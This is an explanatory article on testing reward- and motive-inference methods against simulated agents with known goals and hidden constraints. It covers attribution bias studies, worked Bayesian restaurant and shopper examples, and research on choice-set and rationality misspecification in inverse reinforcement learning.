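# Testing motive-inference systems on simulated agents with known goals and hidden constraints

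## What is a motive-inference test with simulated agents, and what counts as a right answer?

A motive-inference system is a program that infers an agent's goals from its behavior. Suppose one observes a person eating dinner at a Chinese restaurant, the only place open on the street that evening, and infers that the person likes Chinese food. That might be true, but the dinner is no evidence for it, because anyone hungry on that street would have eaten there. This mistake is an attribution bias, in which an observer attributes behavior to the agent's goals or character when the situation explains it. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1960s and call it the correspondence bias or the fundamental attribution error.

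Several kinds of program now infer motives from behavior. Engineers use reward-learning algorithms to work out from demonstrations what a machine should pursue. Cognitive scientists write models of how people interpret one another's behavior, and anyone can ask a language model why a colleague skipped a meeting. Nobody can check the answer with real people, so researchers build simulated agents, whose goals and constraints they set themselves, and show the agents' behavior to the program under test (the observer). A constraint is anything other than the goal that limits what an agent does, such as a blocked path, a missing option, a false belief, or a habit of planning only two steps ahead. The goal and constraints that produced the behavior are the ground truth.

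Knowing the ground truth does not fully settle what the observer should have answered, because an observer that lacks a fact can reason perfectly and still be wrong about the agent. Psychologists have argued about this for decades, especially over one experiment.

### The essay experiment

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba and presented it as another student's exam answer. They varied whether the essay defended or attacked Castro, and whether the exam question printed above it let the writer choose a side or assigned one. Each reader then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for).

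When the writer had chosen the side, readers rated the author of the pro-Castro essay 59.6 on average and the author of the anti-Castro essay 17.4. When the instructor had chosen it, the averages were 44.1 and 22.9. Readers made some allowance for the assignment, since the gap shrank from about 42 points to about 21, but if the assignment explained the essay, the gap should have closed completely. Readers disagreed most about the writer who had been told to defend Castro. The variance of their estimates for that writer was more than eight times that of any other group, apparently because some readers trusted the essay and others dismissed it almost entirely.

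Jones and Harris suspected that some readers had missed the instruction or disbelieved it, so they ran the study again with a debate team adviser assigning the sides. They also had some readers write an essay to order first, to remind them what it is like, but this made no systematic difference. About half of the gap remained again, even though readers of the assigned pro-Castro essay rated the writer's freedom at only 2.08 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. A third experiment used tape-recorded speeches on racial segregation, with a list of ready-made arguments for the speaker to draw on, and listeners did the same thing. Jones and Harris concluded that people take constraints into account but perhaps give them less weight than "a rational analysis" would.

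The finding is solid. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that the large Many Labs 2 project of 2018 replicated a later essay study. Carleton College has collected more than twenty years of classroom ratings with assigned essays on school vouchers, and they show the same pattern. How to interpret the finding depends on what a rational analysis would recommend.

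### Why behavior alone does not settle the goal

Readers of an essay share a rough sense of what people tend to want. A program starts without one, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it cannot get one from observing behavior alone. They describe an agent as a pair made up of a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns the reward into behavior and includes all of the agent's biases and mental limits. The observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R). Any behavior is compatible with any reward, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behavior. More troubling, an agent that maximizes R behaves exactly like one that minimizes minus R. For example, a diner who loves Chinese food and chooses well can order the same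 meals as a diner who hates it and always picks the dinner they like least. More data cannot separate the two explanations, since the proof already assumes that the observer has perfect knowledge of the agent's behavior and surroundings. A preference for simple explanations does not help either, because flipping both signs barely lengthens the description, and some absurd pairs, such as a diner with no preferences and a fixed routine, are simpler than the sensible one.

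The observer must therefore assume something the data cannot show, for instance that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Their theorem concerns limits inside the agent, because they take the surroundings as known. An observer who doesn't know whether a restaurant was open has a second source of uncertainty.

Testing on agents whose goals the tester has written is useful mainly because it shows when an observer's assumption about motives has failed. Suppose an observer attributes every dinner choice to taste. If it can describe tastes freely enough, it can fit a record of human dinners perfectly, and nothing in the record would expose the error. A simulated agent's choices are still ambiguous to the observer, which still needs its assumption, but the tester can check the inferred motives against the goals they wrote.

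### The parts of a test

A test has an agent, a situation, an observer and a score. The agent consists of a goal and a rule for choosing actions. The situation determines the choice set, which is the set of options the agent could actually have taken. The tester decides what to show the observer and what to tell it. The score compares the observer's answer with the ground truth.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, built a typical set of agents. Each moves around a grid on which some squares carry rewards and others penalties, and it may slip sideways at any step. The researchers know the value of every square and the flaw they gave each agent. A myopic agent plans only a few steps ahead, so it walks to the nearest reward without considering a larger one further off. An overconfident agent underestimates the risk of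 slipping and takes the short route beside the penalties. One impatient agent sets out for a large reward but gives in to a smaller one on the way; a more self-aware version foresees the temptation and takes a longer, riskier detour around it. An observer that assumes the myopic agent plans well will wrongly infer that it values the small, nearby reward most. This is attribution bias, even though no obstacle on the grid kept the agent from the larger reward.

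A constraint can be hidden from the observer, from the agent, or from both. In the street with two restaurants, the agent may have phoned and learned that the Japanese place is closed, while the observer does not know this. The agent then has one option, but the observer believes it has two. If the agent does not know about the closure, it may walk to the Japanese place, find the door locked and turn back. That walk reveals more about its tastes than the meal it eventually eats. In a third case, the Japanese place is open but the agent wrongly believes it is closed. An observer that looks only at the street will count two options, though the agent was choosing as if there were one.

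Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, a review of the standard view in psychology, draw a related distinction between constraints that act on behavior directly and constraints that act through the actor's understanding. A hard quiz question defeats a contestant whatever the contestant believes about it, but an audience sways a politician only if the politician knows who is listening. In their example, a senator gives a speech in favor of abortion rights to a women's organization. This looks like pandering, but the senator believes the audience is made up of Catholic priests, so the speech is strong evidence of conviction. The tester of a simulated agent therefore has to record both the state of the world and the agent's beliefs about it.

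Most tests also need an agent that makes occasional mistakes, since an agent that always takes its best option is a poor stand-in for anyone. The usual choice is the Boltzmann rule, under which better options are more likely but never certain. Shah and colleagues give it as a probability proportional to the exponential of an action's expected value. With the customary reliability parameter β added, the chance of taking action a is

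P(a) = exp(β · Q(a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(b)),

where Q is the total reward that the agent can expect after taking the action and the sum runs over every option b in the choice set. At β = 0 the agent picks at random; as β grows it almost always picks the best. If the favorite meal is worth 1 and the other 0, a β of about 2.2 makes the agent take its favorite nine times in ten.

The constraint determines which options that sum includes. If one of two restaurants is closed, only one term remains, so the agent eats at the other with probability 1 whatever it prefers. An observer that still includes the closed restaurant in the sum will wrongly treat the agent's choice as evidence that it prefers the open one.

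To go from behavior back to goals, the observer applies Bayes' rule, which weights each possible goal by how likely it made the behavior:

P(goal | behavior, situation) ∝ P(behavior | goal, situation) × P(goal).

Researchers call this procedure inverse planning. The observer applies the agent's choice rule under each candidate goal and checks which goals would have made the observed actions likely.

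### A worked example

Suppose the agent prefers either Chinese or Japanese food, with a prior probability of 1/2 for each. When both restaurants are open, it chooses its favorite with probability 0.9. The Chinese restaurant is always open, the agent always eats somewhere, and whether the Japanese restaurant is closed does not depend on the agent's preference. The observer sees the agent eating Chinese food.

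When both places are open, an agent that prefers Chinese food eats Chinese with probability 0.9, and one that prefers Japanese food does so with probability 0.1. If the observer knows that both were open and sees the agent eat Chinese, the right answer is a 0.9 probability that the agent prefers Chinese. If the observer knows that the Japanese place was closed, either agent would have eaten Chinese, so the right answer stays at the prior of 1/2.

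In the interesting case, the observer cannot see whether the Japanese place was open but knows that it is closed on 30% of evenings. An agent that prefers Chinese eats it with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.93, and an agent that prefers Japanese eats Chinese with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37. The probability that an agent seen eating Chinese prefers it is therefore 0.93 / (0.93 + 0.37), or about 0.72.

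| What the observer knows about the Japanese place | Chance of the meal if the agent prefers Chinese | Chance of the meal if it prefers Japanese | Right answer for "prefers Chinese" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Closed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Closed on 30% of evenings, not observed tonight | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

By the same calculation, the observer should raise its probability of a street closure from 0.30 to 0.46 after seeing the meal, because a closure would help to explain what the agent did. The 0.72 is a weighted average of the other two answers, with a weight of 0.54 on the 0.90 (no closure) and 0.46 on the 0.50 (closure).

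Suppose the place was closed. An observer that didn't know this and answers 0.72 has made no error, even though the meal was no evidence of a preference. An observer that knew about the closure and still answers 0.72 is biased. Since the two differ only in the information they had, the right standard is an ideal observer, which is a Bayesian calculation that uses exactly the information the tested observer had. By that standard, an uninformed observer that answers 0.90 is also biased, because it has treated a closure as impossible when it happens three evenings in ten. Researchers have since tested language models on restaurant scenes of this kind.

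### Were the essay readers wrong?

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) apply the same standard to people in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”* and conclude that much of the classic evidence for the bias is evidence of sound reasoning. They argue that earlier psychologists compared readers with the wrong benchmark. The "rational analysis" of the Castro essays assumed that writers always do what they are assigned, but real assignments are not that binding. If some fervent opponents of Castro would refuse the assignment or quietly write an anti-Castro essay instead, then a pro-Castro essay is some evidence that its author is not a fervent opponent.

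The restaurant example doesn't show this point because the closed restaurant leaves the agent no choice. Suppose the agent can also go home hungry. With the Japanese place closed, an agent that prefers Chinese food eats at the Chinese place with probability 0.9, and one that prefers Japanese does so with probability 0.6. If both preferences were equally likely at the start, an observer that knows all this and sees the agent eating should put the probability that it prefers Chinese at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. An answer of 0.5 would overcorrect for the closure, because the agent's decision to eat is still some evidence that it prefers Chinese.

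Walker and colleagues make the argument exact with a model in which situation and disposition add up. If a is the probability of an action, then

log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d,

where s is the push of the situation and d the actor's own inclination. Positive numbers favor the action and negative ones oppose it. Their running case is a museum with a donation jar. A visitor with d = 1 gives 73% of the time when nobody is looking, and a watchful attendant who adds a push of about 1.5 raises that to 92%. The observer sees a donation, knows s, and uses Bayes' rule to estimate d. Take a population whose average inclination is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A donation made under no pressure raises the estimate of the visitor's generosity to 0.39. If the jar is missing and the visitor donates anyway (s = −3), the estimate is 0.75. If the attendant has just pleaded that the museum may close (s = 3),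 it is 0.08, which is small but still above zero. The estimate returns to the population average only when practically nobody would refuse.

For the Castro study, they assume that the assignment makes 88% of neutral writers comply and that attitudes vary widely. The ideal observer then draws inferences as the readers did, strongly from chosen essays and more weakly from assigned ones. Under the same assumptions about attitudes, the inference from assigned essays nearly disappears only when compliance exceeds about 98%. They did not fit these numbers to the data and claim only to match the pattern, which holds over a wide range of settings.

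Their best evidence comes from an experiment that reverses the original. In 1982 George Quattrone told readers what the writer already believed and asked how much pressure the situation had applied. Readers inferred pressure toward the essay's position even when the writer's own opinion accounted for it. A simple tendency to overrate character would not predict this result, but the model does, because people who are uncertain about both causes should give some of the credit to whichever one is unknown.

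Gilbert and Malone's review, written long before this paper, contains most of a reply for the standard view. They trace the bias to four sources: the observer does not know about the constraint, misjudges how strong it is, sees the behavior as more extreme because of the setting, or forms a quick impression of character and fails to correct it. An observer who does not know about the constraint may be reasoning soundly from poor information, like the one that answered 0.72, but the other three problems are harder to excuse.

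The two camps come closest on whether readers misjudge the strength of a situation, and both cite the same study. In 1980 Steven Sherman asked students to write an essay supporting a controversial policy. Walker and colleagues note that about 67% complied, which supports their case because it is far from everyone. Gilbert and Malone cite Sherman's other finding, that nearly three quarters of students asked to predict their own behavior said they would not comply. Someone who expects so little compliance will read far too much into an essay, even if the rest of their reasoning is correct. Walker and colleagues concede that a model that assumes people underestimate situations would only rename the bias. But they report that readers in a 1995 repeat of the Castro experiment expected 85% of writers to comply, which does not look like an underestimate. The freedom rating of 2.08 out of 7 also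 shows that readers knew the constraint was strong, though not that they thought refusal was impossible. Writers in the first version of the experiment were also free to choose their arguments. Jones and Harris acknowledged this, and added that they would expect no effect from a speech that the writer had only been handed to read.

The failure to correct is better evidence for a real bias. In an experiment that Gilbert and Malone describe, observers watched a silent film of a nervous woman in conversation. Subtitles told some of them that the topic was sexual fantasies and others that it was hobbies. Undistracted observers allowed for the topic and judged the woman less anxious by nature when it was embarrassing. A second group had to memorize the topics while they watched, so they certainly had the information, but they made no allowance for it. They were like the observer who has heard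 about the closure and still answers 0.72. Walker and colleagues leave studies of distracted observers aside because, they say, these studies take the bias for granted without testing for it. That seems too quick, because a sound reasoner's estimate should have moved with the topic, whatever the exact right answer was, and the distracted observers' estimates did not.

Later work by Scopelliti, Min and colleagues (2018), in *Individual Differences in Correspondence Bias*, points in the same direction. They developed a questionnaire that measures how far a person neglects external demands. Scores on it predicted who would believe a coerced confession, blame people for accidental harm, or ignore the difficulty of a job when judging performance, and did so even when the situational facts were in plain view and after allowing for intelligence. Putting those facts in an easier format improved the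 judgments of the people most prone to the error. A change of format adds no information about how strong a situation is, so this result sits awkwardly with the idea that everyone was reasoning well from their own expectations. (It might, of course, have led some of them to notice a fact they had skipped.)

On balance, Walker and colleagues are right that inferring something from constrained behavior is not in itself an error, and that the essay studies alone cannot show that readers went wrong. The bias is still real in some conditions, especially when observers know the relevant fact but don't use it. The essay dispute remains open because nobody knows how many opponents of Castro would have refused the assignment, so nobody can say how much the readers should have inferred. Walker and colleagues mention a follow-up in which one group estimated how hard it is to toss a coin into various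 containers and another group judged the throwers' skill, but they admit that even those estimates are not ground truth. With a simulated agent, the tester sets the corresponding probabilities in code. The tester who wrote 0.9 and 0.3 into the restaurant example can therefore compute what the observer should have answered, although an observer may still reach that answer through two errors that cancel out.

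### Three ways to score an answer

The most direct score is the probability that the observer gave to the true goal. This score means little for a single agent, so testers have to average it over many. If the agent in the example does prefer Chinese food, the rash observer that answers 0.90 scores higher than the sound one that answers 0.72. But among agents seen eating Chinese food on evenings when the observer could not check the Japanese place, only about 72% prefer it. Averaging the raw probabilities over these agents still gives the rash observer the higher score, 0.67 against 0.59, so this method rewards overconfidence. Averaging the logarithms reverses the order (−0.73 for the rash observer against −0.60, where closer to zero is better), because a logarithm penalizes confident errors heavily. A tester can also directly measure how far an observer's answer is from the ideal observer's.

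Regret measures what the mistake costs. Armstrong and Mindermann define the regret of a policy π, for a reward R, as the return of the best possible policy minus the return of π:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R).

In a test, π is what a helper would do based on the inferred goal, and R is the agent's true reward. For example, a helper books tomorrow's dinner, where the agent's favorite cuisine is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. If the only options are Chinese and Japanese, an observer that gives Chinese a probability of 0.72 and one that gives it 0.90 both lead the helper to book Chinese, so their regret is the same. Now add a food court that suits either taste fairly well and is worth 0.8. The observer at 0.72 favors the food court, with a regret of 0.2, while the observer at 0.90 still books Chinese, with an average regret of 0.28. Regret therefore detects an error only when the error changes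 a decision, which makes it a practical but sometimes insensitive measure. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that a helper with no assumptions about how the agent plans can never rule out a regret at least half as bad as the worst possible.

The remaining score measures prediction in new situations. The tester changes the constraints and asks what the agent will do next. For example, if agents ate Chinese food when the Japanese place was closed, and both places are open the following evening, half of them will eat Chinese. The observer that knew about the closure and still answered 0.72 predicts 67%, and the gap shows its bias. The situation has to change because an observer can be wrong about an agent's motives and still predict its behavior well in the original situation. Gilbert and Malone describe the night manager of a convenience store in a rough district, whose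 job would make almost anyone suspicious. A customer who thinks the manager is suspicious by nature will predict the manager's conduct very well, as long as they meet only in the store. Likewise, an observer that watches a street with one permanent restaurant can believe that everybody loves the food there and never make a wrong prediction.

Scoring an observer on how well it predicts actions requires no access to the agent's goal, so researchers can use this test on people as well. For the same reason, the test misses one mistake. If an agent maximizes R, but the observer concludes that its goal is −R and that it acts to minimize it, the observer will predict every action correctly in every situation. A helper that then pursues −R for the agent will bring about whatever the agent likes least. Regret and the probability given to the true goal both reveal this mistake, but a tester can compute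 them only for an agent whose goal is already known.

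## What goes wrong when the observer misjudges what the agent could have done?

A grocery store sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull pack with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. An observer that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) uses this example to introduce an error in which the observer is wrong about the options the agent was choosing between. The constraint is hidden from both parties, since neither knows that the shopper missed the cheap pack.

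### Dividing by the wrong set of options

Freedman and colleagues use the Boltzmann rule and Bayes' rule from the previous section. If θ is a candidate goal, c the option the agent chose and C the choice set, then

P(θ | c, C) ∝ [exp(β · r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β · r_θ(c′))] × P(θ),

where r_θ(c) is the reward of option c under goal θ, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The agent chose from its real choice set, but the observer has to use the set it believes in. The numerator is the same either way, so the whole error lies in the denominator. An option that the agent never had adds most to the denominator under goals that would have made it attractive, and the observer therefore marks those goals down. In effect, it treats a missing option as a rejected one.

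To illustrate the size of the shift with invented numbers, suppose the store also sells a small bright packet, which the shopper does notice, and that the shopper wants either good value or flashy packaging, each with a prior probability of 1/2.

| Product | Did the shopper notice it? | Reward if the shopper wants value | Reward if the shopper wants flashy packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashy pack | Yes | 1 | 2 |
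| Small bright packet | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Dull, cheap pack | No | 2 | 0 |

With β = 1, either kind of shopper picks the flashy pack over the small packet with probability 0.73, because it is one point better for both. The purchase is therefore no evidence about the goal, and the right answer is 1/2. An observer that wrongly counts the dull pack as an option calculates that the probability of buying the flashy pack is 0.245 for a shopper who wants value and 0.665 for one who wants flashy packaging. It therefore infers that the shopper wants flashy packaging with probability 0.73. An observer that correctly assigns an even chance to the shopper having missed the dull pack should answer 0.59. The first observer's error grows if it assumes that shoppers choose more reliably. At β = 2 it answers 0.88, while the right answer is still 1/2.

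### Five classes of mistake

Freedman and colleagues classify these mistakes with a letter and a number. The number shows whether the observer's set of options is missing some of the agent's options (1), includes extra ones (2), or both (3). The letter shows whether the best option in either set, judged by the agent's true goal, was really open to the agent (A) or only assumed to be by the observer (B). This gives five classes, because B1 is impossible when the observer has not added any options. The classification leaves out cases where the agent picks an option the observer had ruled out, since the observer could then detect its mistake and fall back on some safe behavior.

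The class depends on the agent's goal as well as on the two sets. If the shopper wants value, the pack they missed was the best one, and the observer's mistake is in class B2. If the shopper wants flashy packaging, they got the best pack anyway, and the same mistake is in class A2. In that case, the observer's answer of 0.73 is closer to the truth than the 1/2 it would have given without the mistake. An observer that doesn't know the goal cannot tell which case applies.

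To measure how much such misjudgments harm inference, Freedman and colleagues built four 20-by-20 grids with varying amounts of lava and a goal in the bottom right corner. The simulated agent starts in the top left corner and has 35 steps. Its reward combines a weight on lava, a weight of 2 on reaching the goal, and a weight on each step. The observer knows the weight on the goal and must infer the other two from a single path.

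Six random pairs of choice sets were generated for each class and grid, giving 24 trials per class. The options were paths that would be best under at least one possible reward. The agent took the best path in its own set. The observer then applied the formula twice, once with the agent's real set and once with the wrong one, and planned a route from each result.

They compared the two results by entropy and regret. Entropy measures how spread out a belief is, so a mistaken belief with lower entropy than the correct one is overconfident. Regret here is the true reward lost by acting on the mistaken belief instead of the correctly inferred one. It can be negative because a mistake sometimes moves the observer's belief closer to the truth, as with the shopper who wanted flashy packaging.

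| Class | Options the observer assumes | Was the best option open to the agent? | Usual effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too few | Yes | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too many | Yes | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some missing, some added | Yes | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too many | No | Underconfident | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some missing, some added | No | No clear direction | 2.059 |

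The median regret was zero in every class because the mistaken belief usually led to an equally good route. A tester who reported only the median would therefore have missed the few bad trials that make the averages differ, nearly all of which were in B3. The worst B3 trial had a regret of 24.7, about twelve times the value of reaching the goal, and accounts for half of the total regret in that class. The worst trials in A3 and B2 had regrets of only 1.17 and 1.64.

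Extra options have a less consistent effect on confidence. In the peanut example, the extra option made the observer more confident, but in these grids extra options usually made it less confident. Adding an option shifts belief away from the goals that would have favored it, which can either concentrate belief on fewer goals or spread it more evenly.

B3 is so dangerous because the agent's choice can be the worst option the observer considers. In one example, an agent that dislikes both long trips and lava has only two paths, both long and full of lava, and it takes the one with slightly less lava. A B2 observer knows about both paths but wrongly adds some shorter ones. It still sees that the agent avoided the path with more lava, but infers that the agent likes long trips. A B3 observer doesn't know about the rejected path and compares the chosen path only with shorter and safer ones, so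 it wrongly infers that the agent wants both long trips and lava.

Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that these random choice sets are unrealistic. In a fifth grid they tried a more natural constraint, under which the agent considers only paths that end at the goal, as a person might if they took "goal" to mean the end of the task. The best path avoids the lava and never reaches the goal, so the agent doesn't consider it and takes a long route through lava instead. The observer assumes that the agent considered the lava-free path and turned it down. The resulting belief was underconfident (an entropy change of −0.614) and badly wrong, with a regret of 0.666. This is a B2 mistake, and its regret was about three times the B2 average even though the observer's set differed from the agent's by a single path.

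### When the errors cancel out

Averaged together, A1 and A2 had no effect on regret. Freedman and colleagues proved that this is expected. Let R(C, c) be the reward the observer earns if it assumes choice set C and sees the agent choose c. If the agent's real set is X and the observer assumes Y, the regret is R(X, c) − R(Y, c). If the sets are swapped and the agent still chooses c, the regret has the same size but the opposite sign. If both arrangements are equally likely, the expected regret is therefore zero. The same argument applies to the change in entropy, and the results for A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly. It should also apply to A3, since swapping the sets in an A3 case produces another A3 case. The overconfidence in that class may therefore be due to chance, since there were only 24 trials.

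The proof relies on two assumptions that hidden constraints tend to break. The first is that the agent would choose the same option from either set, so the constraint doesn't affect its behavior. A closed restaurant meets this condition only if the diner would have gone elsewhere anyway. The second is that the observer is as likely to assume too few options as too many. An observer that doesn't know about a constraint assumes too many far more often, because it counts options that the constraint removed.

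Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from purchases. According to *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019), the most common approach is to assume, often implicitly, that every buyer could choose from all feasible options or a known subset of them. This assumption can change the results considerably. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimates what share each brand would have if all buyers considered all brands. In one market, allowing for unknown choice sets raised one brand's share from 17% to 50% and cut another's from 29% to 10%. The true shares are unknown, so the comparison can't show which estimates are more accurate.

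### Should an observer assume more options or fewer?

Freedman and colleagues suggest that an observer in doubt should assume a large choice set, because this makes the harmless A2 mistakes more likely and the disastrous B3 mistakes less likely. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) proposes instead that a robot should underestimate what people can do. In its example, an inexperienced user is teaching a robot arm to carry a cup and can't keep the cup from tipping over. If the robot assumes that the user could have held the cup upright, it concludes that they wanted to spill it.

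The second proposal fits hidden constraints better. The case for large option sets relies on A2, where the agent's best option was available. When a constraint has removed that option, an observer that still counts it makes a B2 mistake. In the peanut example, an observer that counted only the flashy pack would learn nothing from the purchase, which happens to be correct. If the shopper had seen all three products, that observer would be too cautious, but the purchase would not push it toward the wrong goal.

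Assuming fewer options doesn't always help, though. An observer that leaves out the small bright packet but keeps the dull pack gives 0.77, which is worse than the 0.73 it gave with all three products. It has dropped an option that the shopper actually rejected, which brings it closer to the lava example. The observer should keep the options the agent clearly had and drop the doubtful ones. The ideal observer weights each possible choice set by its probability, as in the answer of 0.59, but it needs some estimate of how often people overlook options.

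### When the agent plans badly

An agent may know about all of its options and still evaluate them badly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents of this kind. They began with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state s for an agent that plans perfectly:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)].

For each action a, the sum adds the immediate reward r to the value of the next state s′, weighted by the probability P of arriving there. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Chan and colleagues made each irrational agent by changing one part of this equation. Replacing the maximum with a noisy choice gives a Boltzmann agent. Distorting P gives an optimist, a pessimist or an agent that overestimates its control over events. Lowering γ, or stopping after a few steps, gives a myopic agent.

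They placed the agents in 20 small random worlds with 64 possible goals each. The observer saw up to 30 steps and knew exactly which bias the agent had and how strong it was. For every type of bias except loss aversion, there was some strength at which the agent's goal was easier to infer than the rational agent's, and optimistic agents were the most informative.

A rational agent often does the same thing under different goals. In one grid, a reward worth 4 lies beyond a hole, and a smaller reward is nearby. The rational agent always walks around the hole to the larger reward, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing, so an observer can't tell from its path what the smaller reward is worth. An agent that plans only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward when it is worth 1 and ignores it when it is worth nothing.

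The same thing happened in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge into another lane and the observer had to infer which of four weights it placed on speed. A car that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way with all four weights, so the observer gained only 0.004 of the 1.39 units of information it needed to identify the right one. A car that planned only three steps ahead sometimes drove off the road to overtake when its weight on speed was high enough, and the observer gained 0.70 units.

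Chan and colleagues also proved that the gap can be arbitrarily large. Suppose an agent chooses between an action worth θ, which may be 1, 2, 3 or more, and an action worth nothing. A rational agent always takes the first, whatever θ is. A Boltzmann agent with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time when θ is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3, so its exact choice frequencies reveal θ. An observer would have to watch a great many choices, though, to tell 95% from the 98% that goes with θ = 4. The same difficulty arises with agents that are still learning a task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that near-best performance is not enough to infer an agent's reward, because the agent need not show how it ranks the worse options. If the agent follows the Boltzmann rule, the error in the inferred reward has a limit that depends on how often the agent visited each state.

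This helps only an observer that knows about the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume a Boltzmann agent with β = 10, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its prior. With a myopic agent like the one in the previous section, for example, the observer repeats the peanut mistake because it counts the larger, more distant reward as an option the agent turned down.

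In many cases, an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed a Boltzmann agent. Even an observer that confused two forms of myopia, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, did better. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids specifying the bias at all by training the observer on behavior paired with known rewards.

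### How much harm does a small error do?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that better models of people usually produce better inferences about their goals, but that this is not guaranteed. They proved that when actions vary continuously, an agent can behave almost exactly as the observer's model predicts while the observer gets its goal badly wrong. Their proof uses a contrived agent that departs from the model only at the actions the observer sees. They also proved that the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the average error in the model if the agent responds to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again.

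Their experiments support the reassuring result. They simulated agents that underestimated the chance of slipping on a grid, discounted the future too heavily, or misjudged the engines in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They also trained a program to imitate ten people who played the game and tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. In each case, a more accurate model of the player led to a more accurate inference.

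Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behavior.) Hong and colleagues measured the distance between two rewards by subtracting one from the other. Skalse and Abate object that this measure puts a very weak liking close to a very weak dislike, though the two recommend opposite actions. They instead compare how two rewards rank the possible ways of behaving. They proved that if the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one. The same is true if the observer is wrong about where actions lead, for example because it doesn't know that a path is blocked.

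To see why the discount result holds, suppose we change a reward by subtracting Φ(s) when the agent leaves a state s and adding γ · Φ(s′) when it enters the next state s′. Over a whole path, these changes cancel out except for a fixed amount that depends on the starting state, so the agent behaves exactly as before and no observer can tell the two rewards apart. With a slightly different discount factor, the changes no longer cancel, and the remainder at each step is the difference between the two discount factors multiplied by Φ(s′). Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny difference between the discount factors can leave a large remainder.

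The two papers are compatible because they allow the observer different amounts of freedom. Hong and colleagues left only one number unknown in each test world, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, which left no room for large hidden bonuses. Skalse and Abate allow any reward, and they note that a narrower range might avoid some of their results. An observer with a short, sensible list of candidate goals is therefore much less vulnerable to small errors, as long as the true goal is on the list. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, with the standard models, even an observer who models the agent perfectly may infer a reward that is reliable in the environment where it was learned but fails in a new one.

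A wrong estimate of β does less damage in theory. Skalse and Abate report that it doesn't change the ranking of behaviors, because an agent that chooses less reliably looks just like one with weaker preferences. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the agent's apparent loss grows at most with the square of the error, so the limit for a 10% error is a hundredth of the limit for a 100% error.

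These results assume that the agent follows the Boltzmann rule, and the ranking result also assumes that the observer knows the agent's behavior exactly. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, gave the observer only five pieces of feedback. Overestimating β then did substantial harm, because the observer gave too much weight to the agent's mistakes. Underestimating β did much less harm. They also estimated β from earlier choices made under known rewards, which helped with myopic agents but not with optimistic ones, whose behavior does not resemble random error. Estimating β also helped in a study with seven people when the task was difficult.

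A single β cannot describe people who notice some differences more easily than others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies this problem in the comparisons that companies use to train language models, where a person sees two responses and picks the better one. A nearly even split in their choices can mean that the responses are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to notice. The standard method, the Boltzmann rule with two options, always treats the split as the first case.

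In Xing's example, A is the best response, B is second and C is worst. People prefer A to B about 60% of the time, A to C about 60%, and B to C about 88%, because the flaw in C is easy to see next to B but not next to A. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but the standard method ranks B above A, even with more votes. Xing also examined human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and found patterns that no single scale of quality could produce and that were too strong to be sampling noise. Uneven attention would explain these patterns, but voters who want different things could also produce them.

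## Can an observer work out an agent's goals and limits together?

An observer that assumes the wrong limits will often misread the goal. It can instead treat the limits as a second unknown and infer them along with the goal:

P(goal, limits | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | goal, limits) × P(goal, limits).

Adding up the result over all possible limits gives the probability of each goal. The observer that answered 0.72 in the restaurant example did this with a single limit, the closed restaurant, whose probability it knew. Internal limits are harder to infer, because an observer cannot tell an unusual goal from a flaw in planning by behavior alone. Any method that works needs other information, such as a short list of possible flaws or a collection of agents whose goals are already known.

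### Temptation and false beliefs

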